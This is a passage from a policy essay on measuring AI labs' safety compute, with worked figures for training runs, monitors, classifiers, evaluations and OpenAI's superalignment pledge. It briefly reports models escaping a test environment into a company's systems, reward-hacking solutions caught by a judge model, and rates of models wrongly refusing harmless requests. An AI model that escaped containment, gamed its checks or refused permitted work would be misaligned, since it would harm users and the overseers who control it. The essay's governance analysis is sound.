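Dean and Larsen describe the individual categories more loosely. R&D can count as non-capabilities if its effect on capabilities is "minimal", and running a model internally can count as safety if it has no "significant" effect on capabilities. A project with a slight capability benefit could count as either, depending on which description the person classifying it follows. Dean and Larsen accept that there are many edge cases, but they think the exact definition matters little as long as companies can't use non-capabilities compute in ways that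 greatly advance capabilities. That condition is hard to meet, and they list misclassification among the attacks on their scheme that worry them most, partly because it can happen without deliberate deception.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set three criteria for a definition. Restricting compute for the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially, the restriction should still work when companies reframe their work to get around it, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity. Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities would meet all three criteria, but Westover and Sheffield want a narrower definition, partly so that companies can use their remaining compute to improve safety. They exempt what they call "narrow safety activities", but in doubtful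 cases they would rather classify harmless work as capabilities than let real capabilities work escape the restriction.

Counting mixed work as capabilities is reasonable when designing a speed limit, but it underestimates a lab's safety effort because it excludes work with a real safety benefit.

"Not capabilities" is also a much wider category than "safety". In Dean and Larsen's invented sample disclosure, capabilities R&D takes 64 percent of compute, and most of the other 36 percent is customer traffic and idle chips. Non-capabilities R&D takes only 4 percent of the total, and classifiers that check for misuse take another 4 percent. In a second version, where the company has slowed down, capabilities R&D falls by 45 points to 19 percent. Customer traffic rises by 32 points and non-capabilities R&D by only 7, so most of the compute freed in this example does not go to safety research.

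Even the non-capabilities R&D category may include more than safety. Dean and Larsen describe it on their blog as safety research, but Westover and Sheffield also place "narrow product development" outside capabilities. If product development counts, a company could expand its non-capabilities R&D without doing any more safety work. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) gives the example of separating AI R&D, safety R&D and serving outside users. A separate safety category is better for measuring how much compute goes to safety, though the lab would still need a rule for mixed work.

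### If safety work also improves capability

Some people would say that sorting work into safety and capabilities is meaningless because good safety work also makes models more capable. This objection has some merit. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a guide aimed partly at capability researchers, argues that past and present projects have advanced both at once. Human-feedback training is an obvious example. If much of the best safety research is like this, a strict rule for what counts as safety will give the lowest scores to the labs that do it well.

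Gan's economic model gives a reason to measure the overlap between safety and capability work. In it, a regulator divides a lab's compute between capability research, safety research and customers. If safety work does not also advance capability, committing to fixed shares before anyone knows how well safety research works makes outcomes only slightly worse in the cases he tests. If it does, uncertainty matters more, because the overlap changes which divisions of compute the regulator can choose. These results come from an assumed scenario, but they suggest that the overlap should be estimated, not that the distinction between safety and capability work is useless.

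Much of the work is easy to classify despite the overlap. In the invented week, 84 of the 100 units are either exclusively safety work or capability work, and only the other 16 are in dispute. A lab that applies the same rule every month can show whether its safety share is rising or falling, even if people disagree about the level. Suppose that in a later week the lab spends 4 units on exclusive safety work, 4 on mainly-safety work, 14 on evenly mixed work and 78 on capability.

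| Rule | First week | Later week |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive safety work only | 3% | 4% |
| Mainly or exclusively safety | 9% | 8% |
| The same, plus half of evenly mixed work | 14% | 15% |
| All work with a safety aim at least equal to its other aims | 19% | 22% |

Each row is a fair comparison over time, but one row falls while the other three rise. A fixed rule shows the change in the work it counts, which may not be the change a reader cares about. If labs published the compute in each of the four classes, readers could apply the rule they prefer.

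The rule also has to be applied consistently. If the lab relabelled 3 of the first week's evenly mixed units as mainly safety, its main-purpose share would rise from 9 to 12 percent even though the work had not changed. The narrowest and widest counts would stay at 3 and 19 percent, which is a good reason to publish them alongside any figure in between.

Work that changes slowly is harder to classify. Training against reward hacking might start as a safety team's research project and, a few years later, be a routine part of building a coding agent. A lab that honestly classified this work by its main purpose each year could eventually stop counting it as safety, and its safety share would fall as the practice became standard. To keep its figures comparable over time, the lab could publish a few sample projects with their classifications and recalculate earlier figures whenever it reclassified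 a type of work.

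## Splitting a mixed training run between safety and other aims

Labs usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests in the same training runs that teach it mathematics, code and conversation. They record one compute total for each run, so even after a lab decides which examples count as safety, someone has to work out how much of that total belongs to them.

Labs have good technical reasons to mix safety training with other tasks. In *Olmo 3* (2025), Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues describe a family of models whose training data and code the Allen Institute for AI released in full. When they trained a small model by reinforcement learning only on instructions that a program could check, it followed those instructions better but its chat scores fell. Training on a mixture of tasks kept both scores high. Safety training carries a similar risk, because a model that practised only on harmful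 requests might learn to refuse nearly everything.

Researchers who give safety training its own run don't have to split the compute between safety and other aims. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared five training methods on three models that had lost their built-in refusals, with three random seeds for each combination. The main experiments took about 450 to 600 GPU-hours, including evaluation, and the whole project took 800 to 1,000, all of it safety compute.

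### Labels, direct costs and a key

To split a mixed run, the lab labels every prompt as safety or something else, using the same rule it uses to classify whole projects. During the run, the software records the number of prompts for each label, the tokens the model generates in response, the tokens it trains on, and the time other models take to score its answers.

Some chips serve only one label. If a reward model scores only safety, all its chip-hours are safety compute. Most of the other hours are shared, because the same chips generate rollouts for every kind of prompt and update a single set of parameters. To divide the shared hours, the lab needs an allocation key, a quantity it can measure for each label and use to set that label's share. The single-label and shared hours should add up to the total in the log.

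The easiest way to split a run's compute is by share of prompts, because the lab knows that share before the run starts and can publish it with the dataset. Splitting by share of tokens reflects the compute used more closely, since each token takes roughly the same amount of arithmetic whatever its topic. Timing generation, scoring and updating separately for each label is more accurate than either, but the lab's engineers have to build that timing into the training software.

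Two other approaches don't divide the run proportionally. The lab can assign a whole stage of training to that stage's main aim, or it can estimate the extra compute used for safety by comparing the run with the same run without its safety part.

### One run of a million GPU-hours

Suppose a reinforcement learning run takes 1,000,000 GPU-hours. Five percent of the prompts are safety prompts, and the rest are mathematics and code. The model makes the same number of attempts at each prompt. Safety rollouts average 1,000 tokens because refusals are short, while mathematics and code rollouts average 20,000.

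Safety makes up 5 percent of the prompts, so splitting the run by prompts assigns it 50,000 GPU-hours. Splitting the same log by tokens assigns it about 2,600, roughly one-nineteenth as much. In 100 typical prompts with one attempt at each, the 5 safety prompts produce 5,000 tokens and the other 95 produce 1,900,000, so safety accounts for only 0.26 percent of the tokens.

The token figure is approximate. Because of attention, a 20,000-token rollout takes more than twenty times as much compute as a 1,000-token one, so the true figure for safety may be below 2,600.

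How the software schedules rollouts can push the figure back up. In static batching, the chips take no new prompts until the longest answer in the batch is finished. A short refusal therefore holds its slot for as long as a long proof does, and safety's share of prompts is a better guide than its share of tokens to the capacity it occupies. In continuous batching, the software refills each slot as soon as an answer ends, which brings the split closer to the token share. Ettinger and colleagues used continuous batching. Their rollouts averaged 14,628 tokens with a limit of about 32,000, and they calculated that static batching would have wasted up to 54 percent of their compute.

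Now suppose the lab adds a separate safety reward model that scores every rollout, including the mathematics and code. If it has a tenth as many active parameters as the model in training, scoring takes 0.2 × N FLOP per token, against 8 × N for generating the token and training on it. This adds 2.5 percent, or 25,000 GPU-hours if chip utilization is the same for both jobs. Under the token key, safety now accounts for about 27,600 of 1,025,000 GPU-hours, or 2.7 percent. Nearly all of the increase comes from scoring mathematics and code. If the reward model scored only the safety rollouts, it would add about 66 GPU-hours.

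A reward model as large as the model in training would add 250,000 GPU-hours and raise safety's share to 20 percent. The actual increase would probably be smaller, because chips do more arithmetic per hour when reading text than when generating it. But reward models can take up a good part of a job's hardware. Two of the 8 GPUs ran only the reward model in the safety training described in *SaFeR-VLM* (2025), which covers models that handle both images and text.

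The amount of compute that safety adds to a run depends on what the lab would have done without it. If the lab would have dropped the safety prompts, it would have saved about 2,600 GPU-hours. If it would have replaced them with mathematics and code prompts to keep the total number the same, the run would have taken about 1,050,000 GPU-hours, which is 50,000 more than it took with safety included. Safety's contribution would then be negative, which could be correct as an estimate of added compute but would be absurd as a measure of the lab's effort on safety.

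| Method | GPU-hours for safety | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 50,000 | 5% |
| Tokens | about 2,600 | 0.26% |
| Tokens, plus a small reward model that scores every rollout | about 27,600 | 2.7% |
| Tokens, plus a full-size reward model that scores every rollout | about 252,600 | 20% |
| Extra cost, if the lab would have dropped the safety prompts | about 2,600 | 0.26% |
| Extra cost, if it would have replaced them with mathematics and code | about −50,000 | −5% |

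### What Olmo 3 discloses

Olmo 3 is one of the few recent models for which an outsider can try this calculation. Its training follows the order of stages in Tülu 3, a 2024 recipe, as summarised in *OLMo-Detect* (2026). The model trains first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers using direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model, and finally through reinforcement learning with automatic checks. OLMo 2, the previous generation, already had a category for safety and non-compliance among its roughly 939,000 fine-tuning prompts, and Olmo 3 reuses the safety prompts from Tülu 3.

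These are the figures for the 32-billion-parameter Think model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers:

| Stage | Safety prompts | All prompts | Safety share | Hardware and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples | 86,224 | 2,253,916 | 3.8% | Four runs in parallel, each on 256 H100s for 36 hours |
| Preference pairs | 11,881 | 200,000 | 5.9% | 64 H100s per job, about 18 hours for a set of trial runs |
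| Reinforcement learning | No safety category | 104,869 | None listed | About 5 days on 224 H100s |

The four fine-tuning runs, which tried different learning rates, used a total of 36,864 GPU-hours. Splitting that total by number of prompts assigns about 1,400 GPU-hours to safety. Safety's share by tokens could well be lower, since many of the other examples are long solutions to mathematics problems. Ettinger and colleagues report the number of examples but not their length, though anyone can download the data and count the tokens.

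The reinforcement learning stage took about 27,000 GPU-hours. None of its prompts carries a safety label, although a few of the general chat prompts taken from the Tülu 3 collection may concern safety. Safety accounts for about 2.2 percent of the compute for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning combined, excluding the preference stage. After the first release, the team continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days to produce Olmo 3.1. This added about 113,000 GPU-hours and lowered safety's share to 0.8 percent, although the team removed no safety examples.

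A safety label on a prompt is also weak evidence of what the model learns from it. For the preference stage, the team paired answers from a large model with answers from a very small one to improve reasoning, much as EngGPT2's developers did. It did the same for the safety prompts, which helps safety only if the large model answered them more safely than the small one.

Safety examples can improve other abilities too. In an early test on a different base model, the team fine-tuned on a small set of reasoning problems, with and without added safety examples. Adding them raised the score on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat quality, from 19.0 to 33.0, but slightly lowered scores on a science test and a coding test.

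### A separate branch for alignment

Large open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, tend to come with less detail about the data. Beam, a 501-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model from the company Reflection, is a partial exception. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection trained two "teacher" models from the same checkpoint. The agentic teacher learned mathematics, coding and long tasks with tools, and the alignment teacher learned safety, accuracy, instruction-following and conversation. Each went through fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. Reflection then trained the final model to imitate both, using the alignment teacher for all the safety prompts.

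Counting the alignment teacher's whole training as safety would overstate the safety share, because 58 percent of its fine-tuning examples were the same as the agentic teacher's and only 1.62 percent were labelled safety. The safety examples were short, so they made up only 0.18 percent of the mix by tokens. In reinforcement learning, safety tasks had a fixed weight of 5 percent. Reflection doesn't give the length of the safety rollouts, so this weight can't be converted into a share of tokens or compute.

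The agentic teacher's main run used about 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips for four weeks. Reflection describes the data and method for the alignment teacher and its safety training but gives no GPU-hours for them.

Splitting the agentic teacher's run by prompts or tokens would assign no compute to safety, because the run had no safety category among its tasks. But when a solution to a software or terminal task passed its automatic tests, a judge model checked it for cheating, and a flagged solution lost its reward for being correct. If training against reward hacking counts as safety, some of the run's scoring compute was safety compute that such a split would miss.

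The last stage, in which the final model imitates both teachers, is another mixed run, with 4,096 rollouts per training step drawn from safety and other prompts. Reinforcement learning had raised the alignment teacher's refusal of harmful requests by 8.3 percent in relative terms, but lowered its willingness to answer harmless ones by 10.5 percent. During the imitation stage, refusal of harmful requests fell by 4.4 percent and willingness to answer harmless ones rose by 9.9 percent. Because this stage also changed how safely the model behaved, an account of Beam's safety training that stopped at the alignment teacher would be incomplete.

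Some developers publish only the amount of data, even when safety has its own training run. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a safety-only reinforcement learning experiment on a model with 4 billion parameters. The developers generated eight answers to each harmful prompt and kept the prompts that produced both safe and unsafe answers. This left 13,700 samples for the version of the model that reasons before answering and 6,700 for the version that doesn't. Generating answers to the discarded prompts also used compute, so even the compute for preparing the data can't be worked out from the final counts.

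### Training on a written policy

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a method for training a model on a written safety policy. In OpenAI's deliberative alignment, the model learns to reason about the policy before it answers. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles. A model also makes the comparisons between answers used for reinforcement learning.

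Beam's safety fine-tuning follows OpenAI's method, and *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the steps that use compute. One model receives the safety policy and a request, then writes several candidate answers with their reasoning. A judge model discards answers that help with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. A third model rewrites the reasoning in the remaining answers so that it doesn't seem to recite the policy. Reflection then removes the policy from the prompts and trains the alignment teacher on the results, so that the teacher has to apply the principles without seeing them.

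To estimate the compute, an outsider would need to know the method, the number of requests, the number and length of candidate responses to each, the sizes of the models that write and judge them, and the number of rounds. Two labs could follow the same published method and differ a hundredfold in GPU-hours. A lab could settle this by publishing the GPU-hours it logged for each of data generation, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

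### Which key to use

Measured compute, including the hours spent on scoring, is the best basis for comparing safety with a post-training budget. It treats safety and everything else the same way and includes reward models that a count of prompts would miss. If a lab hasn't measured compute by label, the token share plus the hours of any safety reward model is a reasonable substitute, provided the scheduler doesn't leave many slots idle.

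The prompt share measures how often the model practised on safety during training, so it is useful for comparing two versions of the same recipe. It is a poor basis for estimating GPU-hours unless rollouts of all kinds are about equally long.

Assigning a whole stage to safety works when the stage contains almost nothing else, as in the Qwen3Guard experiment, but it would badly overstate safety compute for Beam's alignment teacher. The extra compute that safety adds to a run is the right figure for estimating what a lab would save by leaving safety out, but it means little unless the lab also describes the comparison run.

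### Why a low token share doesn't show low effort

Token count is a particularly bad measure of effort because good safety answers are often short. Qin and colleagues note that the few words that form a refusal, such as "I cannot answer", largely decide whether a response is safe, so their training method gives those words extra weight. In the invented run, padding every safety rollout to 10,000 tokens would raise safety's share of tokens from 0.26 to 2.6 percent, probably without making the model safer.

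Much of the work also happens before the run. Reflection built Beam's safety examples in rounds. In each round it trained a model, searched for prompts that made the model give harmful answers or refuse harmless requests, and added them to the data. Training these trial models and running the searches used compute, and people wrote the policy and checked the results. The resulting examples make up 0.18 percent of the tokens in one fine-tuning stage.

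Successful fine-tuning can also lower the safety share of a reinforcement learning run, because it leaves fewer safety tasks to train on. Before reinforcement learning, Reflection dropped the safety tasks that the model already handled reliably, so that the run would concentrate on the ones it still got wrong.

The results can also change a lot while the share stays the same. In an early experiment, Reflection increased the alignment teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters and kept the training data and recipe fixed. Wrong refusals of harmless requests fell by 48.7 percent, but the score for handling harmful requests also fell, by 3.1 percent. The larger model presumably needed more compute for each safety example and for everything else, so a share of tokens would not show the difference.

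Olmo 3 gives another reason for caution. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter models after each stage of training. The preference stage, which has the highest share of safety prompts in the Think recipe, made unsafe answers more common. Reinforcement learning, which has no safety category, then made them less common on SORRY-Bench, a test of harmful requests. The Think model gave unsafe answers to 8.9 percent of these requests after fine-tuning and 7.6 percent at the end of training. On a second test, AILuminate, the rate rose from 13.8 to 15.3 percent.

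The developers' safety score for the same model rose at every stage, from 65.8 to 67.7 to 70.7, so the two evaluations differ on the preference stage. Neither isolates the effect of the safety examples, because the rest of the training data also changed between stages. But both the developers' score and SORRY-Bench show the model becoming safer during the stage that would get no safety compute under a split by prompts.

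## Counting monitors, classifiers and evaluations

Dividing a training run's compute between safety and other work counts only the safety work that trains a model. Monitors, pre-release tests and classifiers that screen customers' requests can easily use more compute than safety training does.

Much of this compute is a running cost. A lab may fine-tune a classifier once, but it then runs the classifier on every request it screens. Because training takes about three times as much compute per token as reading, running a classifier overtakes fine-tuning it once the classifier has read three times as many tokens as its training data contained. If the training data came to a billion tokens, a chatbot with 100 million daily users would reach that point in a day even if each user exchanged only 30 tokens with it. (This leaves out the compute for generating the training data.)

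A lab's safety compute can therefore rise simply because its products become popular, without any change in how safely it trains its models.

### Overheads and shares

Labs often publish the cost of monitors and classifiers as an overhead, meaning the extra compute as a percentage of the work they check. A safety share is a percentage of the total, and the total includes the extra compute. If r is the overhead, written as a fraction, then

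share of the enlarged total = r ÷ (1 + r)

If monitoring adds a 20 percent overhead to a workload of 100 units, the total is 120 units and monitoring takes 16.7 percent of it. A lab that can't get more chips gives up the same share of its work, because a workload that used to fill 120 units has to shrink to 100 to make room for its monitors.

Monitoring's share of the lab's total compute is lower still unless the monitors cover everything. If monitoring uses a fraction r of the compute used by the workloads it covers, and those workloads make up a fraction m of the lab's compute before monitoring, the share is rm ÷ (1 + rm). Suppose a lab uses 100 units and monitors 25 of them. If r is 20 percent, monitoring adds 5 units, or 4.8 percent of the new total of 105. If the lab then adds another 25 units of monitored work, monitoring takes 10 of 135 units, or 7.4 percent. The share rises by more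 than half, although the lab's monitors and training methods haven't changed.

### What OpenAI's 20 percent covers

OpenAI expanded its monitoring in August 2026, after its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a code-hosting company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates the monitoring overhead at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", with large differences between workloads.

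The company requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On August 7 it determined that Astra, a stronger model it had not yet released, might have critical cyber capabilities, and it then extended the requirement to all Astra inference with tools. The requirement doesn't cover pre-training or customers' use of Sol.

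The 20 percent is measured against inference compute, so it applies to generating rollouts and not to updating the model. In the small invented run from earlier, where generation took 556 GPU-hours and training took 208, monitoring would add about 111 GPU-hours, which is 14.6 percent of the original run or 12.7 percent of the new total. These figures assume that the 20 percent refers to GPU-hours, but OpenAI doesn't specify the unit. If it refers to FLOP, the overhead in GPU-hours is probably lower, since reading text uses the chips more fully than generating it.

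OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much of its compute these workloads use, so an outsider can't convert the 20 percent into a share of the company's total. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, explains that the system adds 20 percent to the compute used by the workloads it covers, but someone who saw only the headline might think that a fifth of OpenAI's compute goes to monitoring. The figure is unrelated to the 20 percent of compute that OpenAI pledged to a safety programme in 2023.

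Monitoring compute can also fall when a lab becomes more cautious. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks that summer to strengthen its safeguards, and the paused runs needed no monitoring. Meanwhile, it ran smaller training jobs and evaluations, which also used safety compute. The safety share for those two weeks would depend on the drop in monitoring, the safety compute used by the smaller jobs and evaluations, and how OpenAI used the freed chips, so it would be a poor guide to how careful the company was.

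### Sixteen percent of a launch

OpenAI's other published figure is already a share. It comes from *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which describes Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that checks content against written policies. In some launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16 percent of "total compute". That share equals an overhead of 19 percent, because 16 is 19 percent of the remaining 84. This is close to the 20 percent overhead from 2026, though the 2025 figure concerns products and the 2026 figure mostly concerns training and evaluation.

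OpenAI doesn't define "total compute". The most natural reading is all the compute used to serve the new product, including the checks. It could hardly mean the whole company's compute, because if OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving in 2025, as Epoch AI judged, 16 percent of the company's total would be about a third of all serving compute, which is far too much for checking one launch.

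Even if every OpenAI product used 16 percent of its inference compute for safety reasoning, the company-wide share would be much lower. Epoch AI estimates, from documents OpenAI shared with investors, that the company spent about $6 billion on compute in 2024, including about $1.8 billion on inference. At that ratio, safety reasoning would use 4.8 percent of all compute, or 8 percent if compute were split evenly between research and inference.

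Sixteen percent was also the top of a range. OpenAI often launches a model with strict policies and relatively heavy use of Safety Reasoner, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks. The share may therefore be much higher in launch week than a few months later.

The two OpenAI figures also belong to different parts of the lab's accounts. Safety Reasoner checks what customers ask for and receive, so its compute counts as serving, not research. The August 2026 monitoring covers work inside the company, and Constantin reports that OpenAI said it would not bill customers for it. Most or all of that monitoring would count as research compute.

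### When classifiers get cheaper

Anthropic's published overhead for one kind of classifier fell from about 24 percent to about 1 percent in a year. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated that their classifiers added 23.7 percent to the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They calculated this by applying estimated costs per input and output token to a random sample of queries from Anthropic's chat service, assuming an efficient implementation, and did not measure chip time. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the overhead of the replacement at roughly 1 percent for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0.

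The two percentages have different bases. Opus models cost more to run than Sonnet models, so the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to their cost. A classifier that adds 23.7 percent to the cost of running one model would add only 11.9 percent for a model that is twice as expensive to run. This difference may explain some of the fall from 24 percent to 1 percent.

However, most of the fall appears to be real. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the compute for each new design with that for the previous generation of classifiers. The first design used 150 percent as much, the second 27.8 percent and the final one 3.5 percent, which is roughly a 29-fold reduction from the previous generation. The abstract reports a fortyfold reduction because it compares the final design with the first one, which used more compute than the system it was meant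 to replace. Taking 3.5 percent of the original 23.7 percent gives an overhead of about 0.8 percent, close to Anthropic's 1 percent. This check is rough, because the previous generation in the paper's comparison was not exactly the 2025 system.

| Published figure | Base | As an overhead | As a share of the enlarged total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI monitoring, 2026: roughly 20% | The inference it monitors | 20% | 16.7% |
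| OpenAI safety reasoning, 2025: up to 16% | "Total compute" in some launches | 19% | 16% |
| Anthropic classifiers, 2025: 23.7% | Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet without them | 23.7% | 19.2% |
| Anthropic classifiers, 2026: roughly 1% | Claude Opus 4.0 traffic | 1% | 1% |

Anthropic reports that the new system also resists attacks better and refuses fewer harmless requests. But a lab that made this improvement would see its safety share fall if the share included classifiers. Suppose a lab uses 100 units of compute for research, including 5 for safety research, and another 100 to serve customers. Classifiers that add 23.7 percent to serving compute bring safety to 28.7 of 223.7 units, or 12.8 percent. If that overhead drops to 1 percent, safety falls to 6 of 201 units, or 3.0 percent. The safety share falls by about three-quarters, even though the lab does as much safety research as before and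 screens customers' requests better. If classifiers are left out, safety stays at 5 percent of research compute.

Classifiers that use more compute can also give weaker protection. Sharma and colleagues tried three alternatives in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet screened the traffic, following written instructions. All three used more compute than the fine-tuned classifiers and protected the model less well. The team's prototype used much more compute than the version with the 23.7 percent overhead, but Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the two as similarly robust.

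None of this justifies leaving monitors and classifiers out of safety compute. When OpenAI extended its monitoring to more workloads, it used more compute for safety, which would not appear in a count of training alone. A lab could avoid most of the confusion by separately reporting safety training, evaluations, monitoring of its own research and screening of customer traffic. Readers could then see whether a change in the total came from research, from classifiers that use less compute or from more customers.

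### Evaluations

Labs publish much less about the compute they use for evaluations. OpenAI's August post gives no figure for it, although its monitoring rule increases the compute some evaluations need. If a lab uses 10 units of compute on safety tests that let a model use tools, monitoring at a 20 percent overhead adds 2 more, and the lab could count all 12 as safety compute.

An outsider who knows the size of the tests can roughly estimate their compute by applying the generation formula to the model under test and to any model that grades its answers.

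Cunningham and colleagues give enough information to try this. Testers sent about 1.7 million queries to the four versions of the classifier system. Suppose each query took 5,000 tokens, including the answer, and the model had 100 billion active parameters (both figures are invented). The model would then have used about 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. On chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 5 percent utilization, that is about 9,400 GPU-hours, less than 1 percent of the million-GPU-hour training run in the earlier example. This estimate leaves out the classifiers and the graders. Like any count of compute, it also excludes people's time, including the estimated 1,736 hours testers spent on the final version alone.

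Evaluations take a lot of compute when a lab looks for rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in 1 run out of 1,000, the lab needs about 3,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. For behaviour that occurs in 1 run out of 100,000, it needs about 300,000. If each run is a long agent task of 100,000 tokens, with the same model and chips as before, the smaller test takes about 330 GPU-hours and the larger one about 33,000. Repeating the larger test on ten checkpoints during training takes about 330,000 GPU-hours, a third as many as the million-hour training run.

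The compute a lab uses for evaluations depends on how many models and checkpoints it tests, how long the tasks are and how rare a failure it wants to catch. Unlike the compute for screening customers' requests, it doesn't depend on how many customers the lab has. More runs give better evidence, but with diminishing returns. Going from 3,000 to 6,000 runs doubles the compute but only raises the chance of catching the 1-in-1,000 behaviour from 95 percent to 99.8 percent.

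## OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

The best-known figure for safety compute comes from OpenAI's July 2023 pledge to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to finding ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced the pledge and a new research team for this work, led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. OpenAI wanted to solve the core technical problems within four years.

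OpenAI wanted to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then use far more compute to run it at scale. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike as saying "20% of compute is not a small amount".

Less than a year after the pledge, Sutskever and Leike had left and OpenAI had disbanded the team. People familiar with the team's work said it never got the compute. OpenAI says it is keeping the pledge. Both claims could be true, because the pledge can be read as promising amounts of compute that differ by a factor of hundreds.

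### What the team received

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), published by Fortune in May 2024, is the main account of the shortage. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The company set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" capacity in between. According to these sources, managers routinely refused the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn.

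The refusals are important evidence because the team wouldn't have kept asking for more chips if it had run out of experiments. Without them, the team might seem to have been too small to use a fifth of OpenAI's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had capacity equivalent to 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023. A fifth of that is 20,600, or more than 800 for each of the roughly 25 people still on the team when it closed. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source told Kahn that the lack of compute blocked its more ambitious ideas.

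Five of Kahn's sources said the team's access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then on the board, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the team had struggled from the beginning. If so, Sutskever's loss of influence can't be the whole explanation.

All of these sources were anonymous because they feared for their jobs or equity. That fear was reasonable, since OpenAI's exit agreements at the time let it take back the equity of people who criticised it. But a reader can't tell how many sources had seen the compute budgets and how many had heard about them from colleagues.

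Two people have described the shortage under their own names. Leike wrote as he left that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI for three years, told a Senate subcommittee that the team's leaders and many key researchers resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed" (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024). Neither gave a figure for the shortage.

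In April 2026, the New Yorker reported that the team got about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. Tech Brew reported that the magazine's investigation drew on hundreds of pages of internal documents, including memos by Sutskever. Tech Brew's summary doesn't trace the figure to a particular document or person, or specify what total it is a percentage of.

The team's true share could be smaller still if its chips were older than the rest of the company's. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100 at 16-bit precision. If the team had 2 percent of OpenAI's chips, all of them A100s, while everyone else used H100s, it would have had only about 0.6 percent of the company's computing capacity.

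Witnesses in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI testified about the safety teams but apparently said little about their share of compute. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's preparations for more powerful AI, testified that the company had become less focused on research and more on products. Under cross-examination, Piedmont Exedra reports, she agreed that commercial products needed computing power, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". That could weaken the case that the safety teams needed more chips, though she was not speaking about their budgets.

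Piedmont Exedra also dates the closure of the Superalignment team to the end of 2024, which must be wrong, since Kahn reported it in May. Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* says Campbell left at the end of 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded two safety teams, which fits Kahn's date. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury sided with OpenAI. Musk claimed that the company had abandoned its charitable mission, so the verdict doesn't settle whether it kept its compute pledge.

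### OpenAI's side

After the resignations, OpenAI said that it had moved the team's researchers into its broader research arm. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took the argument for this seriously but granted that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority. The move made the pledge harder to track, because there was no longer a separate team whose compute budget could be compared with it. With the researchers spread across other groups, the company has to decide project by project what counts as safety work.

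In July 2024 a group of US senators asked OpenAI, in the *Letter to OpenAI* from the office of Senator Schatz, whether it would honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research. They asked what steps it was taking to do so or, if it would not, what percentage it was dedicating instead. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), chief strategy officer Jason Kwon replied that OpenAI continued to uphold the promise over multiple years. He added that the company had always meant the compute for safety efforts in general, not for a specific team. He did not say how much OpenAI had used so far.

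Altman repeated the point the next day. NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* quotes his post describing a commitment of at least 20 percent "to safety efforts across the entire company".

The original announcement gives some support to the claim that the compute was never for one team. OpenAI said the compute would go to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", called the new team its "chief basic research bet", and added that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI introduced the team and the 20 percent in the same sentence in the opening lines, so it is easy to see why people connected them.

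The announcement gives much less support for reading the pledge as covering safety in general rather than superintelligence alignment. OpenAI said in it that the new team's work was in addition to existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer and to reduce misuse, bias and other harms. A reader in 2023 would reasonably have concluded that the 20 percent was for a new problem and that the existing work had its own compute.

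The wider definition makes the pledge far easier to meet. If OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and customers at the end of 2025, serving took capacity equivalent to about 870,000 H100s. Screening customers' requests would need only 2.4 percent of that to use up the whole 20,600. OpenAI had already reported using up to 16 percent of "total compute" for safety reasoning in some launches. If "safety efforts" includes such screening, OpenAI might have kept its promise without running a single experiment on superintelligence. (If it means only research, as BNN Bloomberg's phrase "safety-related research" suggests, the screening wouldn't count.)

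### Twenty percent of which compute?

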